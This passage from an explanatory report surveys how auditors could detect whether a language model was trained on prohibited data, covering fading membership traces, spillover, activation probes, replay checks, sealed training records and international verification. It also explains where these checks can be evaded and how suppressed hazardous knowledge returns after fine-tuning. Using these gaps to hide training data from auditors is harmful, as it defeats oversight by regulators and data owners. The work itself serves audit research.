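The model's gains on exact sentences, which are close to what a membership test measures, faded at almost the same speed as its gains on paraphrases, which are closer to what a developer wants from the data. Knowledge that combined several facts faded more slowly, but the model gained less of it to begin with.

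A fact probably stops being useful to the developer before its trace disappears. Part of the rise in likelihood can remain after the model has stopped giving the right answer, as with leaked benchmark questions, so an auditor with a good reference model could detect a difference that no longer helps the developer. The main exception is knowledge that a little fine-tuning can revive, as happened with the Enron email addresses.

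Chang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a fact only if it is trained on it again before the gain from the last exposure has faded completely. They call the longest workable interval the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending their forgetting curves, so its exact length is uncertain. It also depends on the training settings, and the estimate became dozens of times shorter when they cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128. A developer who wanted a model to remember rare facts from a prohibited database would therefore probably have to repeat them or use them late in training, and both choices strengthen the trace.

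The advantage from leaked benchmark answers also fades with the trace, and even before then it barely extends beyond the leaked questions. In *Hubble*, models trained on test questions mostly did no better on unseen questions from the same tests.

### Facts learned from a different wording

A model can also learn a fact without learning the wording of the document an auditor has. The *Hubble* researchers trained two models on paraphrases of biographies they had invented. For example, where the main model saw 16 identical copies of a biography, these models saw 16 differently worded versions with the same personal details.

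The researchers then gave the models an original biography with one detail missing and asked them to choose the right detail from a list of at least ten. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was right 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on many paraphrases did better than the one trained on many exact copies. The 1-billion-parameter model couldn't write out the details when prompted.

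By contrast, models trained on reworded questions and answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did no better than guessing on the originals. It is unclear why learning transferred from the biographies but not from the questions.

Banaei and colleagues measured how much of a trace carries over to another version of a document. They inserted some scientific papers into OLMo 2's mid-training data as LaTeX, the markup they were written in. When they tested the model on text extracted from the PDF versions, the trace was about 35% as large as it was for the LaTeX (95% confidence interval 10% to 53%).

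An auditor who tests only one version of a document could therefore miss a model that learned its contents from another version. Asking the model about the contents may work better, if the answers appear nowhere else. The biographies qualified because the researchers had invented them. But these experiments don't show that models remember facts longer than the wording, because the *Hubble* models saw the paraphrases throughout training.

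### General skill in a domain

A developer may care less about particular facts than about making a model better at chemistry, genetics or programming. The re-run of OLMo 2's mid-training gives some evidence that such improvement can be larger than the trace of any one document. Banaei and colleagues compared the model trained on their inserted documents with its near-identical twin on texts that neither had trained on.

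| Texts that neither model trained on | Gain over the twin (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.0421 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.0107 |
| StackExchange posts | 0.0066 |
| Edited versions of Wikipedia pages | 0.0044 |

They call this effect spillover. ArXiv papers supplied 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens. Unseen arXiv papers gained the most, almost twice the 0.0232 nats per token that a paper gained from being included itself. Ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain this, since two official runs with different random seeds differed by only 0.0001 on average on similar texts.

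This is probably because papers in a field share vocabulary, notation and structure. The model learns these common features from thousands of inserted papers, while the details of any one paper appear only once. If the developer later trains the model on lawful papers from the same field, that training will probably reinforce the common features but nothing will reinforce the details, so the skill could remain after the trace has faded.

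The experiment doesn't establish that a developer would keep the benefit. The gain of 0.0421 was measured only once, at the end of mid-training, so it can't show how fast the spillover fades. It also measures prediction rather than usable capability. A gain of that size makes each token about 4% more probable, and the model could achieve it by learning how papers format equations and citations, without getting better at physics. In *Hubble*, for example, models became better at predicting biographies they had never seen, partly because all the biographies used the same template.

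Spillover can also mislead an auditor who takes non-members from a different domain. Banaei and colleagues tested sets of 13 arXiv papers that the model had never trained on, using StackExchange posts as the known non-members. The test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more documents doesn't correct this error, because the whole domain has shifted.

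### Does the skill last through later training?

Two studies found that skill from pretraining can survive later training stages, though neither measured membership signals. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained 135-million-parameter models on web text, then text about music, and finally text about chemistry. For some models, they also included part of the music data in pretraining. They measured skill as the loss on music text held out of training, so remembering individual documents couldn't explain the results.

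Before the chemistry training, the models with and without early exposure were about equally good at predicting music text. Afterwards, the models with early exposure had forgotten less. A test before the chemistry stage would therefore have missed the benefit of early exposure.

Feng and colleagues then trained every model on each music text exactly once, either in pretraining or later. Moving more of these texts into pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry stage but better after it. The final stage had only 200 million tokens, however, so these results provide little evidence of what models would retain after training on trillions.

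Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested capability more directly in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, using mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. They pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. One model saw only general data, while worked reasoning problems made up 20% of the data for the others. All the models then had supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems.

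The general model didn't catch up after fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning the models with early reasoning data led by 19% on the hardest benchmarks. Adding a small set of high-quality problems to the pretraining mix made little difference at first, but raised scores by another 4% after fine-tuning.

Reasoning data made up a fifth of the corpus in this study and appeared throughout pretraining. A prohibited database would usually be far smaller, and its effect might not last as long. To find out whether the skill a model gains from such data outlasts the trace, researchers would have to insert a small specialised collection early, continue training on new data, and measure both the skill and the membership signal at intervals.

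### Why developers use their best data late

Developers usually don't want to put valuable data in the parts of a training run where traces fade most. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) says developers commonly save curated datasets rich in mathematics and code for mid-training, and cites recipes from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and the teams behind OLMo and GLM-4.5. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that mid-training helps most in domains that ordinary web text covers poorly. Many restricted scientific databases probably cover such domains.

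Several experiments support placing data late in training. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) tested placing specialised data at the end of pretraining, while the learning rate was falling. The model used the data 9.92 times as efficiently for code, and 6.37 times as efficiently for mathematics, as when the data was kept for a separate fine-tuning stage. Both options put the data late, so the experiment mainly shows the value of the final part of pretraining.

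The benefit depends on the learning-rate schedule. In a test described in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), developers raised the share of curated data over the last 10% of training. This gave the best benchmark score of the four set-ups tested when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then fell, but it slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling gradually throughout. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that under the usual schedules a model reaches its best data just when it is learning least from each token.

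*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* examined this conflict in more than 250 training runs. The main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The researchers then trained it on another 21 billion tokens, including a fixed amount of mathematics.

| Learning rate during the extra training | Placement that gave the lowest loss on mathematics |
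|---|---|
| Constant | All the mathematics at the end |
| Falling throughout | Mathematics starting earlier, mixed with web text |

The lowest losses came from keeping the learning rate high after training on mathematics began and lowering it only near the end. The OLMo 2 and ImageNet results suggest that this schedule would also preserve traces well, although the study didn't measure traces.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) links benefit and detectability more directly. A training re-evaluation curve shows the finished model's loss on each batch of its training data, in the order it saw them. Where the curve is low, the model still predicts the data from that part of the run especially well. The researchers trained several models, each with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run. The data helped most when placed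 where the curve was lowest, which with some schedules was well before the end.

That is also where an auditor would expect the strongest traces. The curve uses raw loss, without a reference model, so it is only an approximate guide to membership signals. Still, the result suggests that a developer who moved data to a part of the training run that the final model retains poorly would also lose some of the data's benefit.

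There is also evidence that using specialised data earlier helps. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that models did better on music, chemistry and mathematical proofs when developers mixed such data into pretraining and then fine-tuned on them than with fine-tuning alone. This wouldn't help a developer avoid detection, because the model sees more copies of the data and still trains on them last. The early-exposure experiments with music text are more troubling for an auditor, because some of the benefit came from data that the model saw only in pretraining.

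None of these studies measured how much capability a developer would give up for a given reduction in the trace. They show what developers who want the best model tend to do. A developer who expected an audit might accept a worse model to reduce the trace.

### A capability that ordinary tests miss

A model can also keep a capability that no longer shows in its answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models that had never seen certain hazardous text with models that had seen it but no longer showed the knowledge. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens.

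For the first group, the researchers filtered out documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They left the second group's training data unfiltered and suppressed the knowledge afterwards with circuit breaking, a method based on representation rerouting.

They tested the models on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. A model could score 46% on the original benchmark just by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

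On these tests the two groups scored similarly. Suppression worked slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering slightly better on the other version. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the suppressed knowledge quickly returned, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Since the Wikipedia text had nothing to do with the questions, the suppressed models must have kept much of the knowledge. The filtered models also resisted training on related biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

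As with unlearned models, an auditor should therefore test for the capability again after brief fine-tuning, for which even unrelated text may be enough.

But the experiment compares filtering with deliberate suppression, and gradual forgetting may work differently. Circuit breaking makes a small change to a finished model, while long further training on new data may erase the knowledge itself. O'Brien and colleagues also measured the models' answers rather than membership signals. The suppressed models may still have had clear traces of the data in their log-likelihoods, so the results don't show that a capability can remain after the trace has faded.

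### Rules about capabilities and rules about data

Some data rules exist to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous capability. An auditor can check whether such a rule has worked by testing for the capability, even if every trace of the data has gone. If the model can't do the prohibited task, even after fine-tuning, the data probably haven't given it that capability.

The rule would have to specify what help the model may have during the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Whether a model with a search tool passes might therefore depend on what it could look up.

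Other rules, often including copyright licences and privacy restrictions, prohibit using the data, whatever the model learns from them. A capability test can't settle whether a developer has broken such a rule, because a model can gain the same knowledge from lawful sources, or train on a restricted database and then forget it. To show that the developer used the data, an auditor needs a membership signal, reliable training records or witness testimony.

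## What can an auditor still detect, and with what access?

An auditor who can only read a model's answers can rarely detect a document that appeared just once in its training data. With token probabilities, the auditor can measure the faint trace such a document leaves, and may be able to show that a developer used a large collection of documents. With weights and checkpoints, the auditor may also be able to tell when the model was trained on that collection. To confirm that a developer did not use the collection, an auditor needs reliable records of the training run.

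### Testing a single document

In the OLMo 2 re-run, Banaei and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.767 for documents that the model had seen once, but detected only 3.8% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Even for this result, they needed the near-identical twin as the reference, and no real auditor would have such a twin.

The share of members caught was so low because the average trace was smaller than its standard deviation across pairs. Members therefore usually scored a little higher than their partners, but few scored higher than 99% of the non-members.

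A flag is also weaker evidence here than it was for papers seen eight times. If half the documents tested were in the training data, 79% of the flagged ones would be too. That share would fall to 17% if one in 20 of the documents tested were in the training data, and to under 1% if one in 500 were.

Banaei and colleagues found two ways to detect more members. Dividing each document's score by its standard error gives more weight to differences that are consistent across many tokens, and this raised the share detected to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document helped even more. With a single threshold, arXiv papers determined the cutoff for every other type, because the model had become better at predicting arXiv papers in general.

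With both changes, the test caught 31.4% of members, though only 12.5% of full-length arXiv papers. Short, formulaic texts were the easiest to detect. With separate thresholds alone, the test caught 52% of StackExchange posts. These rates are rough, because only a few high-scoring non-members determined each threshold.

Even the improved test would seldom justify claiming that a model was trained on a particular document. Banaei and colleagues tried a procedure designed to keep errors to about 5% of the documents it flagged. When half the candidates were training documents, it flagged 1,265 of the 4,832 that the model had been trained on. It flagged about five when training documents made up 5% of the candidates.

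### How many documents a collection test needs

To test a whole collection, the auditor pairs each prohibited document with a similar one that the developer is known not to have used. The auditor scores both, subtracts the unused document's score from the prohibited document's score, and averages the differences. If the developer didn't use the prohibited documents, the average should be close to zero. Adding pairs doesn't change the expected average, but it reduces the random variation around it in proportion to the square root of the number of pairs.

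The number of pairs needed depends on the standardised effect, *d*:

d = average difference within a pair / standard deviation of that difference

n ≈ [(z₁ + z₂)/d]²

Here z₁ sets the false-alarm rate and z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a collection that the developer used. For a 5% false-alarm rate z₁ is 1.645, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.842, so n ≈ 6.18/d². With the twin as the reference, *d* is 0.71 and n is about 12.3, which rounds up to 13 pairs.

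| Reference model | AUC for one document | Standardised effect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical twin (the exact counterfactual) | 0.767 | 0.71 | 13 |
| Model retrained on the official data in another order | 0.745 | 0.68 | 14 |
| Published checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 0.27 | 87 |

The published checkpoint is a poor reference because the model learned many other things during mid-training, and these improved its predictions for some documents more than others. The retrained model is almost as good a reference as the twin because changing the data order makes little difference. On texts that neither of two official runs had seen, the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.0075 nats per token.

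But the retrained model used exactly the right data mixture, because the Allen Institute publishes it. An auditor of a closed model would have to guess the mixture or persuade the developer to train a reference model under supervision. Retraining only the suspect stage would take less compute than retraining the whole model. Mid-training, for example, covered just over 1% of OLMo 2 1B's training tokens.

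If forgetting halves the standardised effect *d*, the auditor needs about four times as many pairs, because *d* is squared in the formula. The next table applies the formula to the result with the twin, at 80% power.

| Share of the standardised effect left | Pairs needed at 5% false alarms | Pairs needed at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 31 |
| Half | 50 | 123 |
| A quarter | 197 | 491 |
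| A tenth | 1,227 | 3,067 |

A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for an accusation, since one innocent developer in 20 would fail the test. Cutting the rate to 0.1% requires only about two and a half times as many pairs, so an auditor with a close reference could still detect the use of a restricted database of several thousand records after nine-tenths of the effect had faded. With the published checkpoint as the reference, the auditor would need about 8,500 pairs after the same fading, even at a 5% false-alarm rate.

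These numbers are only a guide. They depend on the assumptions that the variation between pairs stays the same as the trace shrinks and that each pair provides independent evidence. They are also based on one small model's recent exposures.

### Why more documents can't fix a bad comparison

Pooling reduces random error but not systematic differences between the two sets of documents. After fading to a tenth of its original size, the trace in the OLMo 2 experiment would be about 0.002 nats per token. If the prohibited documents scored that much higher than the non-members for some other reason, a large enough test would falsely indicate a violation.

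Differences of this kind can easily be much larger. For example, the spillover in the OLMo 2 re-run would create a gap of about 0.035 nats per token between arXiv papers and StackExchange posts that the model had never seen. Testing more papers would make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

Formatting can cause the same problem. In one part of the experiment, Banaei and colleagues inserted papers as LaTeX code and compared them with papers whose text came from PDF files. The twin had trained on neither group, but its scores still separated them with an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers put both groups in the same format, the AUC fell to just below 0.5, about the level expected by chance.

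An auditor can look for such errors by running the same comparison on a model known not to have trained on the prohibited collection. If the comparison suggests that this model also trained on the documents, the two sets are badly matched. The owner of a restricted database could avoid much of this problem by choosing some records at random and never sharing them. The withheld records would then differ from the shared ones only by chance.

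### What the weights add

An auditor with access to the model's weights can use methods that help reveal suppressed knowledge, such as brief fine-tuning. The auditor may also be able to tell from the model's activations roughly when it learned something.

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, in six stages, each on facts about a different set of famous people. They replaced the people's names with invented ones so that the model couldn't rely on what it had learned in pretraining. They then gave the model a new question about each name and recorded its activations. On these they trained a linear probe, a classifier based on a weighted sum of the activations, to tell whether a name came from the first stage or the last.

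The probe was right about 90% of the time on names it hadn't trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially the older ones. Differences in the model's loss or confidence didn't fully explain the result, so activations may contain evidence that token probabilities don't.

Part of this signal survived further training. The researchers trained the model for another 30 passes over the data from all six stages mixed together, so nothing in this training favored keeping the stages distinct. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, leaving roughly a third of its original advantage over guessing.

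Repeating or extending a training stage can change the signal. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an early stage again, the names from that stage moved to the most recent position. Training on one stage for three times as long also moved its names toward that position. An auditor could mistake a document that the model saw often for one that it saw recently.

To train such a probe, an auditor also needs examples whose position in training is known. One result suggests a way to avoid this requirement for pretraining data. The direction that separated the last two fine-tuning stages also put the four earlier stages in the right order. An auditor might therefore fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on two sets of new documents, one after the other, and use the direction that separates them to estimate when older material appeared in training.

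Krasheninnikov and colleagues left that idea to future work. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, and only on fine-tuning data. Each name appeared in several training examples, so the results don't show whether a probe could date a document that appeared only once among trillions of training tokens.

### Checkpoints from close to the exposure

An auditor with a checkpoint saved soon after the model trained on a document can measure the trace before most of it fades. In the OLMo 2 re-run, traces of early documents were nearly five times as strong in such checkpoints as in the final model. If the variation between pairs were the same in both models, an auditor using the early checkpoint would need only about a twentieth as many documents.

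An auditor with a series of checkpoints can also check whether the prohibited documents and the non-members are a fair comparison. If the prohibited documents are simply easier to predict, their scores should be higher at every checkpoint, including those from before the suspected exposure. A real trace appears only once the model reaches the documents, so the auditor can look for a sudden change in scores between two checkpoints.

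A jump could have an innocent cause. If the developer began training on lawful papers from the same field at that point, the model would get better at predicting the prohibited papers too. Non-members from the same field would show a similar jump, so the auditor still needs them as a comparison.

An auditor can also use the timing of a jump to check the developer's records. If the checkpoints were as closely spaced as in the re-run, a jump would narrow the search to about 2.1 billion tokens of the training log. This works only if the developer kept the checkpoints and hands over the real ones.

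### Checking training records by replay

A genuine training transcript would settle whether the developer used a document. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed checks on whether a transcript is genuine, called proof of training data. The developer gives the auditor the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The auditor then tests whether training on those data could have produced those checkpoints.

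The most direct test is replay. The auditor loads a checkpoint, trains it on the data listed for the next segment of the run, and compares the result with the next recorded checkpoint:

replay error = (distance between the replayed and recorded weights) / (average distance that the two sets of weights moved during the segment)

Even a truthfully reported segment gives a small replay error, because hardware introduces random variation into the calculations. Choi and colleagues simulated segments in which the developer had also trained on undeclared data. The replay error revealed the undeclared data in one case where it came from the same source as the declared data and added 50% to the total, and in another where it came from a different source and added 5%.

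Replaying a complete run would cost as much as the original training, so an auditor would replay a random sample of segments. If a share *p* of the segments is false, the chance that *k* replays include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5% of segments are false, 59 replays give a 95% chance of finding one, but the chance drops to about 6% if only one segment in 1,000 is false. The auditor therefore also needs a test that takes less compute than replay and can cover every segment.

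Choi and colleagues based this test on forgetting. A model usually fits a text best just after training on it, so each checkpoint should fit the data listed immediately before it especially well. They checked whether the loss fell more during each training segment on that segment's data than on held-out text, much as Lesci and colleagues later did. If it didn't, the auditor would suspect that the checkpoint came from different data and replay that segment.

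On average, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters clearly fitted the data from each segment best at the checkpoint immediately after it. Pythia models showed the same pattern, more clearly in the larger ones. The auditor needs to test only about 1% of the data, so checking the whole run adds about 1.3% to the cost of training.

The proposal also fixes the order of the data. The developer computes a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The hash then determines the random order in which the model sees the examples. A different dataset would produce a different order, which wouldn't match the traces in the checkpoints. This makes it much harder to construct a false transcript that fits the same weights. The argument that weights alone can't prove unlearning depends on such false transcripts being possible.

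A random order would also help an auditor use the order-based test for whether one model derives from another. That test also needs the transcript, and it is valid only for texts that the developer shuffled together. If the developer moved from web pages to mathematics partway through, an unrelated model that is good at mathematics might seem to match the training order. The auditor should therefore test each stage of training separately.

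### What these checks can miss

Choi and colleagues describe their tests as an opening proposal and don't prove them secure. The memorisation check covers only the data the developer lists, so it can't reveal undeclared data unless the auditor already has copies to test. Replay may also miss small additions. Choi and colleagues say their method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations. An auditor with a list of prohibited documents can do better by looking for a sudden trace of them at every checkpoint.

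The check also weakens near the end of training, when the learning rate is low and data leaves smaller traces. Developers tend to put their most valuable data in this stage. Tests of the final model partly make up for the weaker check.

Reinforcement learning leaves a larger gap. The model generates much of its own training data during training, so the developer can't fix the order in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the developer generates the data instead, but this remains a proposal.

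Replay also requires suitable hardware. *OVIG* (2026), another replay proposal, notes that it must tolerate small differences between processors. Honest developers will fail the test if the tolerance is too narrow, and a small amount of undeclared data could pass if it is too wide.

### Securing records while training runs

A developer could withhold records or alter them after the run. To reduce this risk, newer proposals require the developer to commit to each record during training, before anyone knows which parts the auditor will check.

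*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies this to fine-tuning. The developer saves the full training state at regular intervals and seals the records cryptographically, so any later change would break the seal. After the records are sealed, a random draw selects the steps for the auditor to replay.

*SciCheck* (2026) seals records at the end of each epoch with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many records into a single value that changes if any record changes. The developer publishes that value, learns which segments the auditor has drawn, and can then delete the rest. The developer therefore never has to store more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments already drawn. Large language models are often trained with only about one pass over their pretraining data, so their developers would need to seal records at shorter intervals to get the same saving.

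*Training Witnesses* stores a hash of each batch and a compact summary of the weights before and after each update, and it replays a random 1% of updates during the run. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. In tests that added, removed or replaced training data, it almost always detected changes large enough to affect the model's behaviour. The memorisation check of Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect added data in the same tests.

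With such a record, an auditor could look up a prohibited document even if the model had forgotten it. But the largest model tested is far smaller than a commercial one. The fast version also relies on protected software running on the developer's own machines, and assumes that the developer can't tamper with or imitate it.

Cryptography could also let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing the data. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a zero-knowledge proof of training shows that a developer carried out every update correctly on data it had already committed to. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which the developer commits to a list of permitted examples before training, then supplies a proof with each update that the batch came from that list.

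Such proofs would be stronger evidence than a failed membership test, because they would rule out the use of other data during the period they cover. But they are slow. *Training Witnesses* cites a system that takes just under a second per update for a network with only 10 million parameters. Fine-tuning is the most practical use so far, because a developer can train a few added layers and leave the original weights unchanged. However, a proof that covers only fine-tuning can't show which data went into pretraining.

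### What proposals for international agreements say about records

An international agreement would need records that stay reliable even if a government tries to hide a violation. Baker and colleagues propose replaying samples of each declared training run and comparing the total computing used by the declared runs with the most the data centre could have done. If the declared runs account for nearly all of that capacity, a large undeclared run is unlikely. Both sides would run the checks on computers they trust, so inspectors could test data and weights without taking them away.

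Inspectors would also have to understand what the data are. A hash can identify an exact copy of a prohibited document but not a reworded one. Membership tests have a similar weakness, as Ertan and colleagues found with fine-tuned models. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest examining the data directly, for example by comparing word statistics with those expected for the declared type of data, tracing samples back to public sources, or having a capable AI model read them. They note that each method has weaknesses.

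Some proposals would collect evidence outside the developer's control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would hash all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would keep the data. Inspectors would keep only the hashes, but could later ask for the data behind any hash and check it in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would give inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

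This would make it risky for a developer to bring in a restricted database and leave it out of the training log. But the design focuses on models already serving customers, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it to other systems to replay training and determine whether data are lawful. They have not yet built the device, though they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Data that a model generates inside the data centre for its own training wouldn't pass through the device.

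Similar monitoring inside a data centre would produce far more data. Baker and colleagues estimate that recording all traffic on a single connection between servers or chips would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Inspectors would therefore have to sample the traffic at random or analyse it as it passed.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews designs in which a secure processor attached to an AI chip would record hashes of the training data and could help confirm that certain operations didn't take place. The paper describes methods for verifying training transcripts as still at an early stage. Security features in commercial chips already protect customers who share cloud computers, but they would need to be much stronger to resist a government with physical access to the hardware.

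Physical access could help inspectors while these methods are still in development. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that data centre inspections can often substitute for missing technology. They also expect it to be very hard to set up a computing facility that both sides trust to replay runs.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give inspectors continuous access to declared computing sites. If the available methods couldn't rule out prohibited uses of the chips, the operator would have to switch the chips off. But the draft mainly covers large training runs, and watching how a developer uses its chips doesn't reveal which documents it trains its models on.

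Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Developers could also start storing sealed records now, before reliable methods for analysing them exist. These records wouldn't fade as traces in the weights do, and the possibility of better analysis years later might deter violations.
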